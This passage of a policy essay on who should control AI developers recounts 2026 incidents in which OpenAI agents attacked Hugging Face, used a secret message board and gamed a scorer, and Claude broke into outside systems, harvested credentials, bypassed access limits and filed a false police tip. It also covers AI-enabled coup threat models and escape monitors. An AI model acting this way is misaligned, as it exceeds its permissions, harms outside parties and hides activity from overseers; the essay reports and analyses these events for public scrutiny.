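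After pressure from other AI executives, OpenAI said it would publish a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune (2026). It published the report on August 26, along with the separate report by METR and Redwood. It had hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its main findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

OpenAI gave METR and Redwood unusually good access, including about 1,300 transcripts that contained the agents' private reasoning. It twice invited them back after they raised questions or pointed out gaps in the data. But OpenAI also chose what they could study, and the investigation excluded the agents' later break-in at OpenAI, the company's inquiry and its planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove almost any non-public information from their report. METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of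 free access to OpenAI's models.

METR disclosed all these conditions. It said that, except where its report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. It also admitted that fear of discouraging companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. The US National Transportation Safety Board has less reason to worry about this when it investigates an air crash, because it can demand evidence and publish its findings even if the airline objects.

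The outside work still added to OpenAI's account of the attack. OpenAI named looking up solutions online as a primary cause, although it also described the agents' worries about the scorer. METR concluded that the agents cared more about the scorer than about the answers, so hiding the answers better would not have removed their main motive. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI left out the exact prompt it had given the agents, which would have helped outsiders judge how far it had encouraged them.

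### What Anthropic found in its own records

According to Digital Trends, OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and on July 30 disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed some transcripts. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, and discovered a fourth case, from January.

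In all four cases, Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty setup had connected it to real systems. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) describes a session in which the model found a password, gained control of a system, collected more credentials and read one person's private information, continuing until it ran out of tokens.

Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those and found no other case as serious. Few developers are known to have searched their records on this scale. But the result depends partly on Claude's ability to recognize misconduct by other versions of Claude, and Anthropic's first search had already shown that a large set of transcripts can easily go unchecked.

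On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious behavior. Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real websites, used a software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact "minimal", briefed the White House and notified each agency. Anthropic did not name the organizations, partly at their request, so outsiders can do little to check its judgment.

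The Philadelphia police spoke publicly about a false tip on an unsolved murder. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the tip on July 18, after Anthropic had told it to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. The tip did little damage, but the delay was much too long. If the tip had sent detectives after an innocent person, they could have spent more than two months on a false lead before the company warned them.

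Anthropic and OpenAI both changed their practices. Anthropic built a monitor that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test before they take effect, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Both companies slowed some of their work. But neither stopped developing frontier models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

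### What voluntary disclosure is worth

The best defense of both companies is that they published embarrassing failures when no law required it. California's SB 53 requires companies to report only to the state, and mostly only incidents that hurt somebody. A company with worse intentions could have said nothing about the false murder tip, which the police had not noticed. Anthropic also published its October report only weeks before it sold shares to the public, when bad news could have been especially expensive.

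Disclosing failures also makes honest companies look worse than silent ones. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, so developers that have published no failures may still have had some. If the public punishes only the companies that disclose failures, fewer companies will disclose them.

But the defense is stronger for Anthropic's disclosures than for OpenAI's. Hugging Face had already published news of the attack and reported it to law enforcement, so OpenAI could not count on its role staying secret. A company that discloses voluntarily can also stop doing so, and Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report after such incidents. The companies' record in 2026 is good evidence that some current managers are willing to admit mistakes that did limited harm,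 but much weaker evidence that they would admit one that could bankrupt the company.

### Lobbying and political spending

A developer's interests often match the public's, since it earns money by selling people something they want. Their interests diverge over risk, because the developer bears only part of any harm. Companies also spend money to influence the rules that could make them bear more of it.

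Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Election spending was larger. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes state-by-state regulation of AI, raised about $125 million that year. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Meta planned to spend about $65 million on state elections in 2026. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

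These sums are small for the industry. At Anthropic's recent rate of spending, $125 million would pay for little more than a day of compute, but it could decide many primary elections. Legislators need advice from people who understand the technology, and Anthropic's donation shows that companies do not all want the same rules. The danger is that developers outspend their critics or try to discredit them, and the public hears mainly from developers. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites a case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site that tried to discredit its critics.

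Lobbying also weakens accountability. Courts, customers and shareholders can all punish a developer, and special trusts can replace some of its directors, but a company that helps write the law can influence what the courts can punish.

### What elections and courts add

Governments are supposed to serve the public, and in a democracy voters can replace leaders who don't. That gives a democratic government a better claim than any company to decide which risks society should take. People harmed by an AI system can usually vote, even if they were never customers of its developer.

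Free elections and a free press also help people find and correct mistakes. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no major famine had occurred in a functioning democracy, because governments there cannot easily ignore hunger that newspapers report and voters resent. In China, by contrast, officials who feared punishment hid the food shortages of the Great Leap Forward, and tens of millions of people died. How far a government can be trusted therefore depends heavily on what kind of government it is.

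Even democracies can be slow to correct a government's mistakes. From 2016 the Australian government used an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to demand money from people who had received welfare payments. The system spread each person's annual income evenly over the year, so it often attributed earnings to weeks when the person had not worked. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts by this method alone, and about a week later it conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. It later promised to refund A$721 million for about 470,000 debts. Courts and journalists took more than three years to correct the mistake, and AI can change a great deal in that time, as it did in the two years between OpenAI's o1 and GPT-6 Astra.

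Governments also lack expertise. Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the most capable public bodies in the field, yet its tests led to 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet in 122 runs, according to Digital Trends. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to push malicious code into a real software project. Anthropic said the institute had removed the model's safeguards and set no specific limits on how it could use the internet, according to KRDO. The company and the institute had both overestimated how safely they could test the model, and the institute, like the companies, published what had gone wrong.

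US policy has also shifted too often for anyone to rely on it. The administration dropped a rule on exporting model weights in 2025, then imposed export controls on two Claude models in June 2026 and lifted them within three weeks. In September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The next month, the government's new AI task force took its first action after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). Some of these changes were reasonable responses to new information, but together they make it hard to predict what the government will tolerate.

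The most serious objection to trusting governments is that they control armies, police and prisons. A company can cheat its customers or cause an accident, but it cannot legally imprison its critics. Leaders can also weaken the bodies that oversee them. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate wrongdoing inside federal agencies. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. That month Trump also removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had criticized the NSA's bulk surveillance, leaving it with one member, too few to start new investigations.

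### How AI could make a coup easier

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, examines the worst form of this abuse. Their argument has four main steps:

1. Anyone who seizes power illegally needs help from many people, such as soldiers, police and officials.
2. Those people can refuse, which prevents some coups and deters others.
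3. Advanced AI could do much of their work.
4. A small group that controlled such AI could therefore seize power without asking many people for help.

A recent case supports the first two steps. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Some commanders did not carry out orders to drag legislators from the building. The legislators voted against martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. An army of obedient machines might have removed the legislators before they could vote.

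Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person instead of the law. A developer's executives, or a spy on its staff, could secretly train models to serve them, then wait for the government to install those models throughout its military. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use its skills in strategy, hacking and weapons design against everyone else.

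The third step is the furthest from being true today. Robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks (Lynch 2026, *Inside the AI Index*), so they will not replace infantry soon. But a coup may not need robots that can do such tasks. Drones, surveillance and cyberattacks could replace some soldiers much earlier, and office software could replace many of the officials whose refusal would otherwise slow a coup.

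Secret loyalties may also be hard to hide. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while a fourth that could only talk to the model failed. This suggests audits can work if auditors get enough access. But the teams knew that something might be wrong, and a plotter with a large budget would try harder to deceive auditors.

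Exclusive access is less likely while several companies have models of similar ability, but that could change if one developer automated its research and pulled far ahead. People plotting a coup would also need AI that reliably obeyed them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did things nobody had asked for, and a leader who used such agents in a coup might lose control of them too. Better methods for making AI obedient would help plotters as well as honest users, so it is dangerous to design AI to obey whoever is in charge unless it also refuses clearly illegal orders.

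Davidson and colleagues' argument about coups applies to both executives and heads of state, but a head of state starts much closer to success. A president already commands the armed forces and needs only to remove the people who might refuse, whereas an executive would have to build an army or secretly gain control of one. The argument gives a good reason not to let one person control how a military's AI systems behave, though it does not establish how likely a coup is.

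### Whether governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

Peter Barnett has the opposite worry, that governments may become too weak to stop AI development if they decide it is too dangerous. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. He argues that governments should keep the ability to restrain AI development even if they do not yet want to use it.

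Barnett starts from a possible plan for restraining AI development. Governments would ban training runs above a certain size, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centers, track the production of new chips, and restrict research that makes the limit easier to evade. They would also check that rival countries were doing the same. The plan focuses on training because a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

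Barnett lists 15 ways in which this plan could fail, and rates five of them as almost impossible to reverse. They fall into four groups:

| What could go wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| Governments lose track of hardware | Smugglers scatter chips among secret sites |
| The limit on training stops working | New methods let developers train dangerous models with far fewer chips |
| Someone builds a dangerous model | Its weights spread before officials can act |
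| Restraint becomes politically impossible | The economy depends on AI, and companies lobby against limits |

Existing evidence partly supports the worry about hardware. Five companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so most of it would be easy to find. But a limit on compute fails if even a small share escapes it. Epoch's median estimate of smuggled compute, 660,000 H100-equivalents, is almost four times what it would take to train a model like Grok 4 in 100 days. Those chips are probably spread among many owners, and nobody has shown that such owners could train a frontier model together over the internet. However, Barnett warns that developers keep publishing better methods for training across separate sites.

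Better training methods could make even a well-enforced limit obsolete. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Grok 4's training run would occupy about 170,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days. After just under five years of progress at the slowest rate, or about 15 months at the fastest, 1,000 would be enough to train an equally capable model in the same time. These estimates come from a period when developers could experiment freely on huge clusters, so progress might slow if governments limited training. The range is still too wide to say how long a limit would last.

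Barnett's point about finished models is harder to answer. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and training creates many copies. A developer that deleted a dangerous model could not prove it had deleted every copy. A government that waits until a model is clearly dangerous may therefore act too late.

The argument is weaker in its assumption that restraint is all or nothing. The June directive against Fable took a leading model away from the public within days, because Anthropic kept the weights on its own and its partners' servers and chose to comply. Governments might keep this power over the largest companies long after losing track of smaller ones. That would not stop every dangerous model, but it could still gain some time.

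Acting early also has drawbacks. Barnett recommends tracking chips, limiting how many chips small buyers can purchase directly, and having those buyers rent computing from large cloud companies instead. This would make AI easier to monitor, but it would also strengthen Big Tech and give governments a convenient way to cut off their opponents' access to computing. The measures that make restraint possible could help the kind of ruler Davidson and colleagues fear, unless courts and legislatures controlled how officials used them. Barnett's other proposals, such as reporting dangerous capabilities and protecting whistleblowers, carry much less of this risk.

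### What surveys of trust measure

Americans have little trust in either companies or governments to handle AI. In a 2025 survey by the polling company Ipsos, only 31% said they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed, according to Lynch's summary of the 2026 AI Index.

Other questions give different answers:

| Survey | Question | Result in the United States |
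|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, August 2024 | Confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 62% had little or none |
| Pew, August 2024 | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% had little or none |
| Pew, spring 2025 | Trust in one's own country to regulate AI effectively | 44% had some or a lot, 47% little or none |
| Gallup and Bentley University, May 2025 | Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly | 31% had some or a lot |

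The difference between 31% and 44% probably reflects wording more than a change in opinion, because the surveys were only months apart. "Your country" may bring to mind more than the current administration, and "effectively" does not mean "responsibly". The ranking also depends on which countries a survey covers. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, people in Greece trusted their country to regulate AI much less than Americans trusted theirs. Pew's two 2024 questions suggest that Americans distrusted companies and the government about equally, but one was about making rules and the other about building and using AI, so the figures are not directly comparable.

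Surveys of public trust don't show which organization is trustworthy. In Pew's 2025 survey, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Both groups were judging the same government, so their answers must partly reflect which party was in power. People also lack the information they would need to judge. For example, almost nobody outside OpenAI could have known in June 2026 that its agents were using a secret message board.

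Censorship can raise trust by hiding failures. In a 2025 survey by the public relations firm Edelman, 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. Chinese respondents may have had good experiences with the technology, but their press also cannot freely report on how the government uses it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that people should aim to place trust well, which sometimes means trusting less. Surveys are more useful for predicting whether the public will accept a policy than for deciding who deserves power.

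### Whether rivalry protects the public

If neither companies nor governments pass all four tests, the public might be safer when each can resist the other. In 1788, James Madison made a similar argument for dividing the powers of government, writing that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". In 2026, there were signs that companies and governments could resist each other. Anthropic refused to supply AI for mass surveillance of Americans, a court ruled that the government had illegally punished the company, and officials showed that they could take a model off the market.

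Rivalry between companies and governments protects the public only when the two want different things. A company that wants contracts and a government that wants better surveillance can both gain at the public's expense. Some of their ties are already close. The NSA has reportedly used Anthropic's most capable models with the company's engineers on site, OpenAI has reportedly considered giving the US government a 5% stake, and Greg and Anna Brockman gave $25 million to a political group that supports President Trump. None of this proves a corrupt bargain, and cooperation can be useful, for example when officials test a model before release. But a government that owns part of a developer, or depends on it in a war, has less reason to expose the developer's failures.

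An alliance of this kind would be especially dangerous in the scenarios Davidson and colleagues describe. It would combine a president's legal command of the military, which a developer lacks, with the developer's AI, which may be better than any the president has. Rivalry also does little to prevent mistakes that both sides share. If a company and a government both underestimate how well a model can escape from a test, neither will correct the other.

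Much of the correction in 2026 came from outside both the developer and its own government. Hugging Face was able to catch OpenAI's agents because their attack reached its own servers. Anthropic found its fourth break-in because it was preparing records for METR. In September the Financial Times revealed that Anthropic had not given Britain's AI Security Institute access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Anthropic announced a testing agreement with METR a day later, according to Infosecurity Magazine, though it may already have been planning one. Unlike Hugging Face, which could act on an attack on its own servers, METR and the institute depend on the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model.

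## Proposals to change who owns or controls the developers

Some reformers want the public to share in AI developers' profits. Others want to give officials votes or a final say over releases, or to replace private development altogether. Each proposal would weaken one incentive and create another:

| Proposal | What would change | Incentive it would weaken | Incentive it would create |
|---|---|---|---|
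| Small government stake | Who gets the profits | Voters' reasons to oppose AI companies | Officials gain when the company's value rises |
| Senator Sanders's bill | Half of ownership and votes | Directors' pressure to put investors first | Voters come to depend on AI dividends |
| Full nationalization | Ownership and all decisions | The need to make a profit | Managers compete for budgets and political favor |
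| Public developer alongside private ones | Who has access to AI | Governments' dependence on suppliers | Officials favor their own model |
| One allied project | Who trains frontier models | Racing among Western companies | Rival countries fear the project and speed up |
| International inspectorate | Who may train and release models | Countries' fear that others are cheating | Cheaters hide chips and training runs |

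### OpenAI's 5% offer

In early July 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the US government a 5% stake. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* explains that OpenAI wanted other developers to do the same, so that American households could share in the gains from AI. The shares might, for example, go into the new government-backed investment accounts for children. According to Tom's Hardware, Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated they would take part.

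A person familiar with the talks called them very preliminary, and no deal appears to have followed. A deal would probably need an act of Congress. OpenAI had first taken the idea to the White House more than a year earlier, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

The 5% stake would have been worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation, or about $125 for each American. At the company's latest target valuation of $1.25 trillion, it would be worth about $184 per person. The federal government already taxes corporate profits at 21%, so 5% of what remains would raise the public's share of OpenAI's future profits only to about 25%. One advantage of a stake over a tax is that it can gain value before the company makes any profit.

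A 5 percent public stake in OpenAI would barely change how its managers behave, since they would still gain from faster growth. It could do more to change how officials and voters treat the company. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) describes a small public stake as possible "political insurance" against harsher regulation. In Patterson and Mallaby's podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Mallaby suspects that OpenAI wanted to show investors, before selling shares to the public, that the government would help it win business.

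### When a regulator owns shares

A government that owns part of a developer loses money if it delays the developer's next model. If a delay cut the value of a $1.25 trillion company by a tenth, the government would lose $6.25 billion on a 5% stake and $62.5 billion on a 50% stake. OpenAI's offer raised this problem immediately, because the White House was still deciding when the company could widely release its most powerful models.

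Taxes already give a government some interest in companies being profitable, but tax revenue comes from the whole economy and arrives over many years. A large shareholding can lose value within minutes of an official's decision, and the loss is public. A stake in OpenAI alone would also give officials a reason to favor it over Anthropic. Equal stakes in every developer would remove most of that favoritism but give officials a reason to be lenient with the whole industry.

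The government's stake of about 10% in Intel shows how officials may behave when the government is a shareholder. Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400% by July 2026, in a strong market for chip companies. Mallaby describes a New York Times report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had called executives, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, to ask them to consider Intel as a supplier. Lutnick also reportedly warned OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 without approval. If he had been promoting OpenAI's products at the time, he would have had a reason to allow the release.

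As safeguards, Kalash proposes that a separate fund hold the shares, with few or no voting rights, and that the ministries that regulate or buy AI have no part in running the fund. Companies would get no bailout and no exemption from competition or liability law. These rules would help, but a president who appoints both the regulators and the fund's managers could still pressure both.

A time limit would also help. Patterson recalls that after the 2008 financial crisis the US government owned about 92% of the insurer AIG and 60% of General Motors, and sold both stakes within about five years. OpenAI's proposal has no obvious end date, because its purpose is to share profits that may be decades away.

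### Senator Sanders's bill

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of each large AI company. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825), introduced on June 18, 2026, would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue. The bill counts revenue from data centers, AI chips, advanced robotics and models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, so it would cover Nvidia as well as OpenAI.

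Each company would pay a one-time tax in new shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the government, and an investor who had owned 10% would then own 5%. The company would owe more shares whenever it later issued stock, including to employees. Investors would almost certainly argue in court that this was an unconstitutional seizure of property rather than a tax.

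A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business. The separation could slow development more than the government's votes would, since Google and Meta pay for much of their AI with advertising profits.

A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and choose as many directors as those shares allowed. The president would appoint the members from lists that congressional leaders supplied, and the Senate would have to confirm them. Members could not own shares in AI companies or work for one within five years after leaving. The directors they chose would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at investors' expense. These duties go well beyond what Anthropic must do as a public benefit corporation.

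With exactly half the votes, the commission could block a proposal but would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass its own. The Office of Senator Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* describes using the votes both to block harmful decisions and to push for helpful ones. The outcome is harder to predict at Anthropic, where the government's half of every class of stock could include copies of the special shares that belong to the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It is unclear who would then choose most of the directors.

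Shared ownership could also make a race safer, because an owner with half of every company would care less about which one won. If that cut enmity from 0.5 to 0.25 in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with an advantage of 0.2 would choose a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.4. But the bill forbids the commission to use its votes in ways that coordinate how rival companies compete. The rule is meant to prevent a cartel, but it might also prevent the commission from arranging a pause by all the developers.

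The promised payments would create a new incentive to speed up AI development. Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion, and Congress could spend 5% of its value each year, or $350 billion, which is about $1,000 per person. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from company dividends. Since other investors would own the other half, the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year, more than five times Alphabet's profit in 2025. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable.

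Voters who came to rely on the payments might punish politicians who slowed AI down. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half to save money, and two years later a candidate who promised to restore it in full was elected governor.

The commission might also be less independent than it looks. A president could remove its members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but members of the Federal Trade Commission had the same legal protection when President Trump dismissed two of them in March 2025.

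Roll Call considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and Columbia Gorge News found that it had no listed cosponsors just after its release. The bill will lapse in January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both houses pass it first. The broader idea of a government stake in AI companies has more support. Trump has said that such a stake could be "a partnership with the American public", and Vice President JD Vance has said that the president prefers equity to cash payments.

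Some people want the public to share the profits without owning the companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested taxing AI companies or capital gains to support people who lose work permanently. With a tax, officials would have no shares whose value they might try to protect, but they would also have no shareholder votes. Sanders wants those votes so that the public can "stand up and say no" to harmful developments, although a regulator with the power to block releases could also do that.

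### Full nationalization

In August 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders made a conditional case for full public ownership in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They argued that frontier models may never make lasting profits because they are expensive to train, lose their value within months and compete with free models that are only slightly worse. If investors abandon OpenAI and Anthropic, Schneier and Sanders want the government to take over the companies and split each in two. The research side would become a national laboratory supervised by Congress. The computing side would operate like a water or electricity utility, often under local or regional ownership.

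A product that is a poor investment can still be valuable to its users. If innovators capture as little of the value they create as Nordhaus estimated, users could lose far more than investors when a developer closes. A takeover after a collapse would also cost much less than buying Anthropic at its offering price. But the collapse has not happened, and Anthropic's share sale in November set a record.

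A public laboratory would not need to please investors, so it would be freer to delay a dangerous model or publish its training data. Its managers would need money from Congress instead, and might promise quick results to get it. Keeping staff would also be difficult, since Schneier and Sanders want to match pay to civil service levels. After a crash, researchers would have less stock to lose by staying, but any surviving private developer could still offer them more than the government.

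R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Adam Thierer, argues against every form of government ownership, including small stakes. R Street is a think tank that favors free markets. Thierer describes competition as a process of discovery, in which many companies try different ideas and customers show which ones work. Under public ownership, he argues, officials would decide which companies, methods and uses deserved support. He prefers taxes or rules that apply to businesses generally.

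This objection is strongest against a takeover of the whole industry. Schneier and Sanders propose rescuing two companies that have already failed in the market, while Google and others could keep competing. Thierer also treats faster innovation as a benefit, which people who think AI is already moving too fast would dispute.

In *Who should own AI?*, Khanna (2026) describes the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett's case for nationalizing parts of the AI industry. They argue that AI, like nuclear technology, can do great good or great harm. They also worry that a few firms will turn economic power into political power, and they want the public to benefit from technology that grew out of publicly funded research. Khanna replies that a government can fence off a reactor but cannot recall software already copied onto millions of laptops. He also thinks a government-run laboratory might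 be safer but would probably be slower and less capable.

Khanna's reply is right about models that anyone can download, but it is weaker for the next frontier model, because its developer needs a vast number of chips, which are much easier to find than copies of a model. Khanna accepts that the case for nationalization is strongest for the few companies that train such models, and sees little reason to nationalize chipmakers or start-ups that build on other companies' models.

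Several readers of Schneier's blog raised the more serious objection that the current administration would not run the companies for the public good. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because, unlike a government laboratory, it was a separate company that could take the government to court. A president who controlled the best models and the military would also be closer to the kind of coup that Davidson and colleagues describe.

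### Public AI alongside private companies

A government can build its own models without taking over an existing developer. Schneier and Sanders name Switzerland, Spain and Singapore as countries that already run public AI laboratories. In September 2025, Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing center released a model called Apertus, along with its weights, training code and details of its data. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its training took roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations, about an eightieth of the estimated number for Grok 4.

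Apertus gives researchers a model they can study in full, which no leading private developer offers. A public model can also serve as a backup for a government that falls out with its supplier. But a public model does little to change private companies' incentives unless it is good enough to take their customers. Officials may choose their own model for public services even when a private one would work better.

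A public developer that matched Anthropic's recent rate of spending on compute would use about a fifth of the $200 billion that Schneier and Sanders cite for federal research and development. It would also add another competitor near the frontier, which usually makes a race more dangerous in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Public money therefore seems better spent on safety research, independent testing and services that companies neglect.

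Governments could also ask for access instead of ownership. Kalash suggests that companies that benefit from public computing, energy or contracts should provide something in return, such as computing time for universities or access for safety testers. This would help outsiders find a developer's mistakes without giving the government shares whose value officials would want to protect. But the developer would have a reason to choose friendly testers unless someone else selected them.

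### One allied project

Belfield proposes a joint project of the United States, its democratic allies and leading Western companies. The partners would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, build a data center in the United States and train one frontier model as a pilot. If the pilot succeeded, they would build larger data centers. Chipmakers would then sell their best chips first, and eventually only, to the project, which would absorb the remaining private and national efforts.

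Belfield ranks this plan against company-led and national projects on seven qualities, using judgment rather than measurement. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostile competition and resistance to misuse. A national project comes first on security. Private projects come first on feasibility, and the allied project comes last. The main reason for these rankings is that partners would notice and question dangerous decisions. For example, a president would find it hard to plan a secret attack with AI if several governments and companies had to know about the training.

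Belfield uses the Manhattan Project as an example of what to avoid. Its leaders hid the funding from Congress, most of the Cabinet and the vice president, and the United States denied Britain and Canada access to the bomb after the war despite their help. Supporters of a national project, such as the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, cite it for its speed and the priority it received. The comparison is poor in either case, because AI companies already have hundreds of millions of customers, while atomic weapons had no commercial market in 1942. The Manhattan Project also cost less, at about $30 billion in today's money. Anthropic has committed to paying more than twice that in the year after September 2026.

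Belfield wrote in 2024 that frontier training might soon become too expensive for almost any company, so allies would have to share the cost. Anthropic's large spending commitments make that argument look weaker. Allies can offer more than money, though, because the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan control essential steps in making chips.

Partner countries might get little power in return. Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions after consulting its partners, which could leave if they disagreed. But a country that had given up its own frontier development would find it hard to leave. The June 2026 directive on Fable and Mythos applied even to citizens of America's closest allies, so partners would have reason to demand firm guarantees of access.

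Intelsat, the international satellite organization, offers a model with formal votes, which Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar examine in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Eleven countries founded Intelsat in 1964 to build a global communications network. Votes depended on investment, so the United States began with about 61%, but its share fell as other countries joined. Intelsat shows that allies can jointly own a valuable commercial technology under American leadership. However, the United States needed partners because the satellites were useful only with ground stations abroad, whereas an American AI company can sell to foreign customers without sharing control with their governments. Satellites also carried less risk than advanced AI might, since spies could not copy one and a faulty one endangered few people.

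### Whether one project is safer than several

Hadshar and Tom Davidson asked in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) whether merging Western developers would be an improvement at all. They considered three effects:

- **Racing.** A merger would end the race among Western developers. It might increase the West's lead over China by pooling chips, or reduce it by removing competition and frightening China into a greater effort.
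- **Power.** A single project would have no Western rival to expose its abuses or offer customers an alternative, and it would probably be close to the government.
- **Security.** One project would be easier to guard than several, and the government might help to protect it. But it would be a more valuable target, so spies would try harder.

A single project could be more or less secure than several companies. Suppose three equally advanced companies each have a 30% chance of losing their weights to spies. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 66%. A single project would be safer only if its own risk were lower than that.

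Hadshar and Davidson guessed that a merger would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but they were very uncertain. They recommended improving whichever arrangement emerges instead of pushing for a merger. This advice is sensible because a merger would be hard to undo. Governments can require better security and outside testing from several companies now, and these would still be useful if the companies merged later.

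### International inspection

Belfield also proposes an International AI Agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Each country would regulate its own developers, and the agency would check that the rules worked. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, countries that failed the checks could not import advanced AI chips. Countries would join to get the chips, and would have less reason to race if they could see others following the rules.

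Inspectors would need to detect secret training runs without seeing a company's data. In one method that Belfield describes, they would send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an unreported training run might not answer in time. In another, chips would start a large run only after every party had approved it with a digital signature.

AI is easier to control than nuclear technology in one respect. Belfield reports that each item on the international list of controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. But developers need less compute each year to reach a given capability, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays roughly the same, so inspectors would have to look for ever smaller groups of chips. As China made more of its own chips, it would also have less to lose by not joining.

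Even the IAEA cannot force a government to obey. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the next year and tested a bomb in 2006. An AI agency would face the same limit, and a country that withdrew could copy a model far more quickly than it could build a bomb.

Current agreements are much weaker than this. On November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Those that signed included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", which could let each developer decide for itself when to allow testing. They set no deadlines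 or common limits on risk.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Guterres cannot make them do so. A treaty would bind only the countries that ratified it, and the United States and China can each veto any UN Security Council attempt to impose rules. In July, OpenAI's Sam Altman had proposed an international forum under American leadership that would set standards for AI. China would be unlikely to accept rules from such a forum, so the forum could reduce competition among American and allied developers without ending the rivalry between the United States and China.
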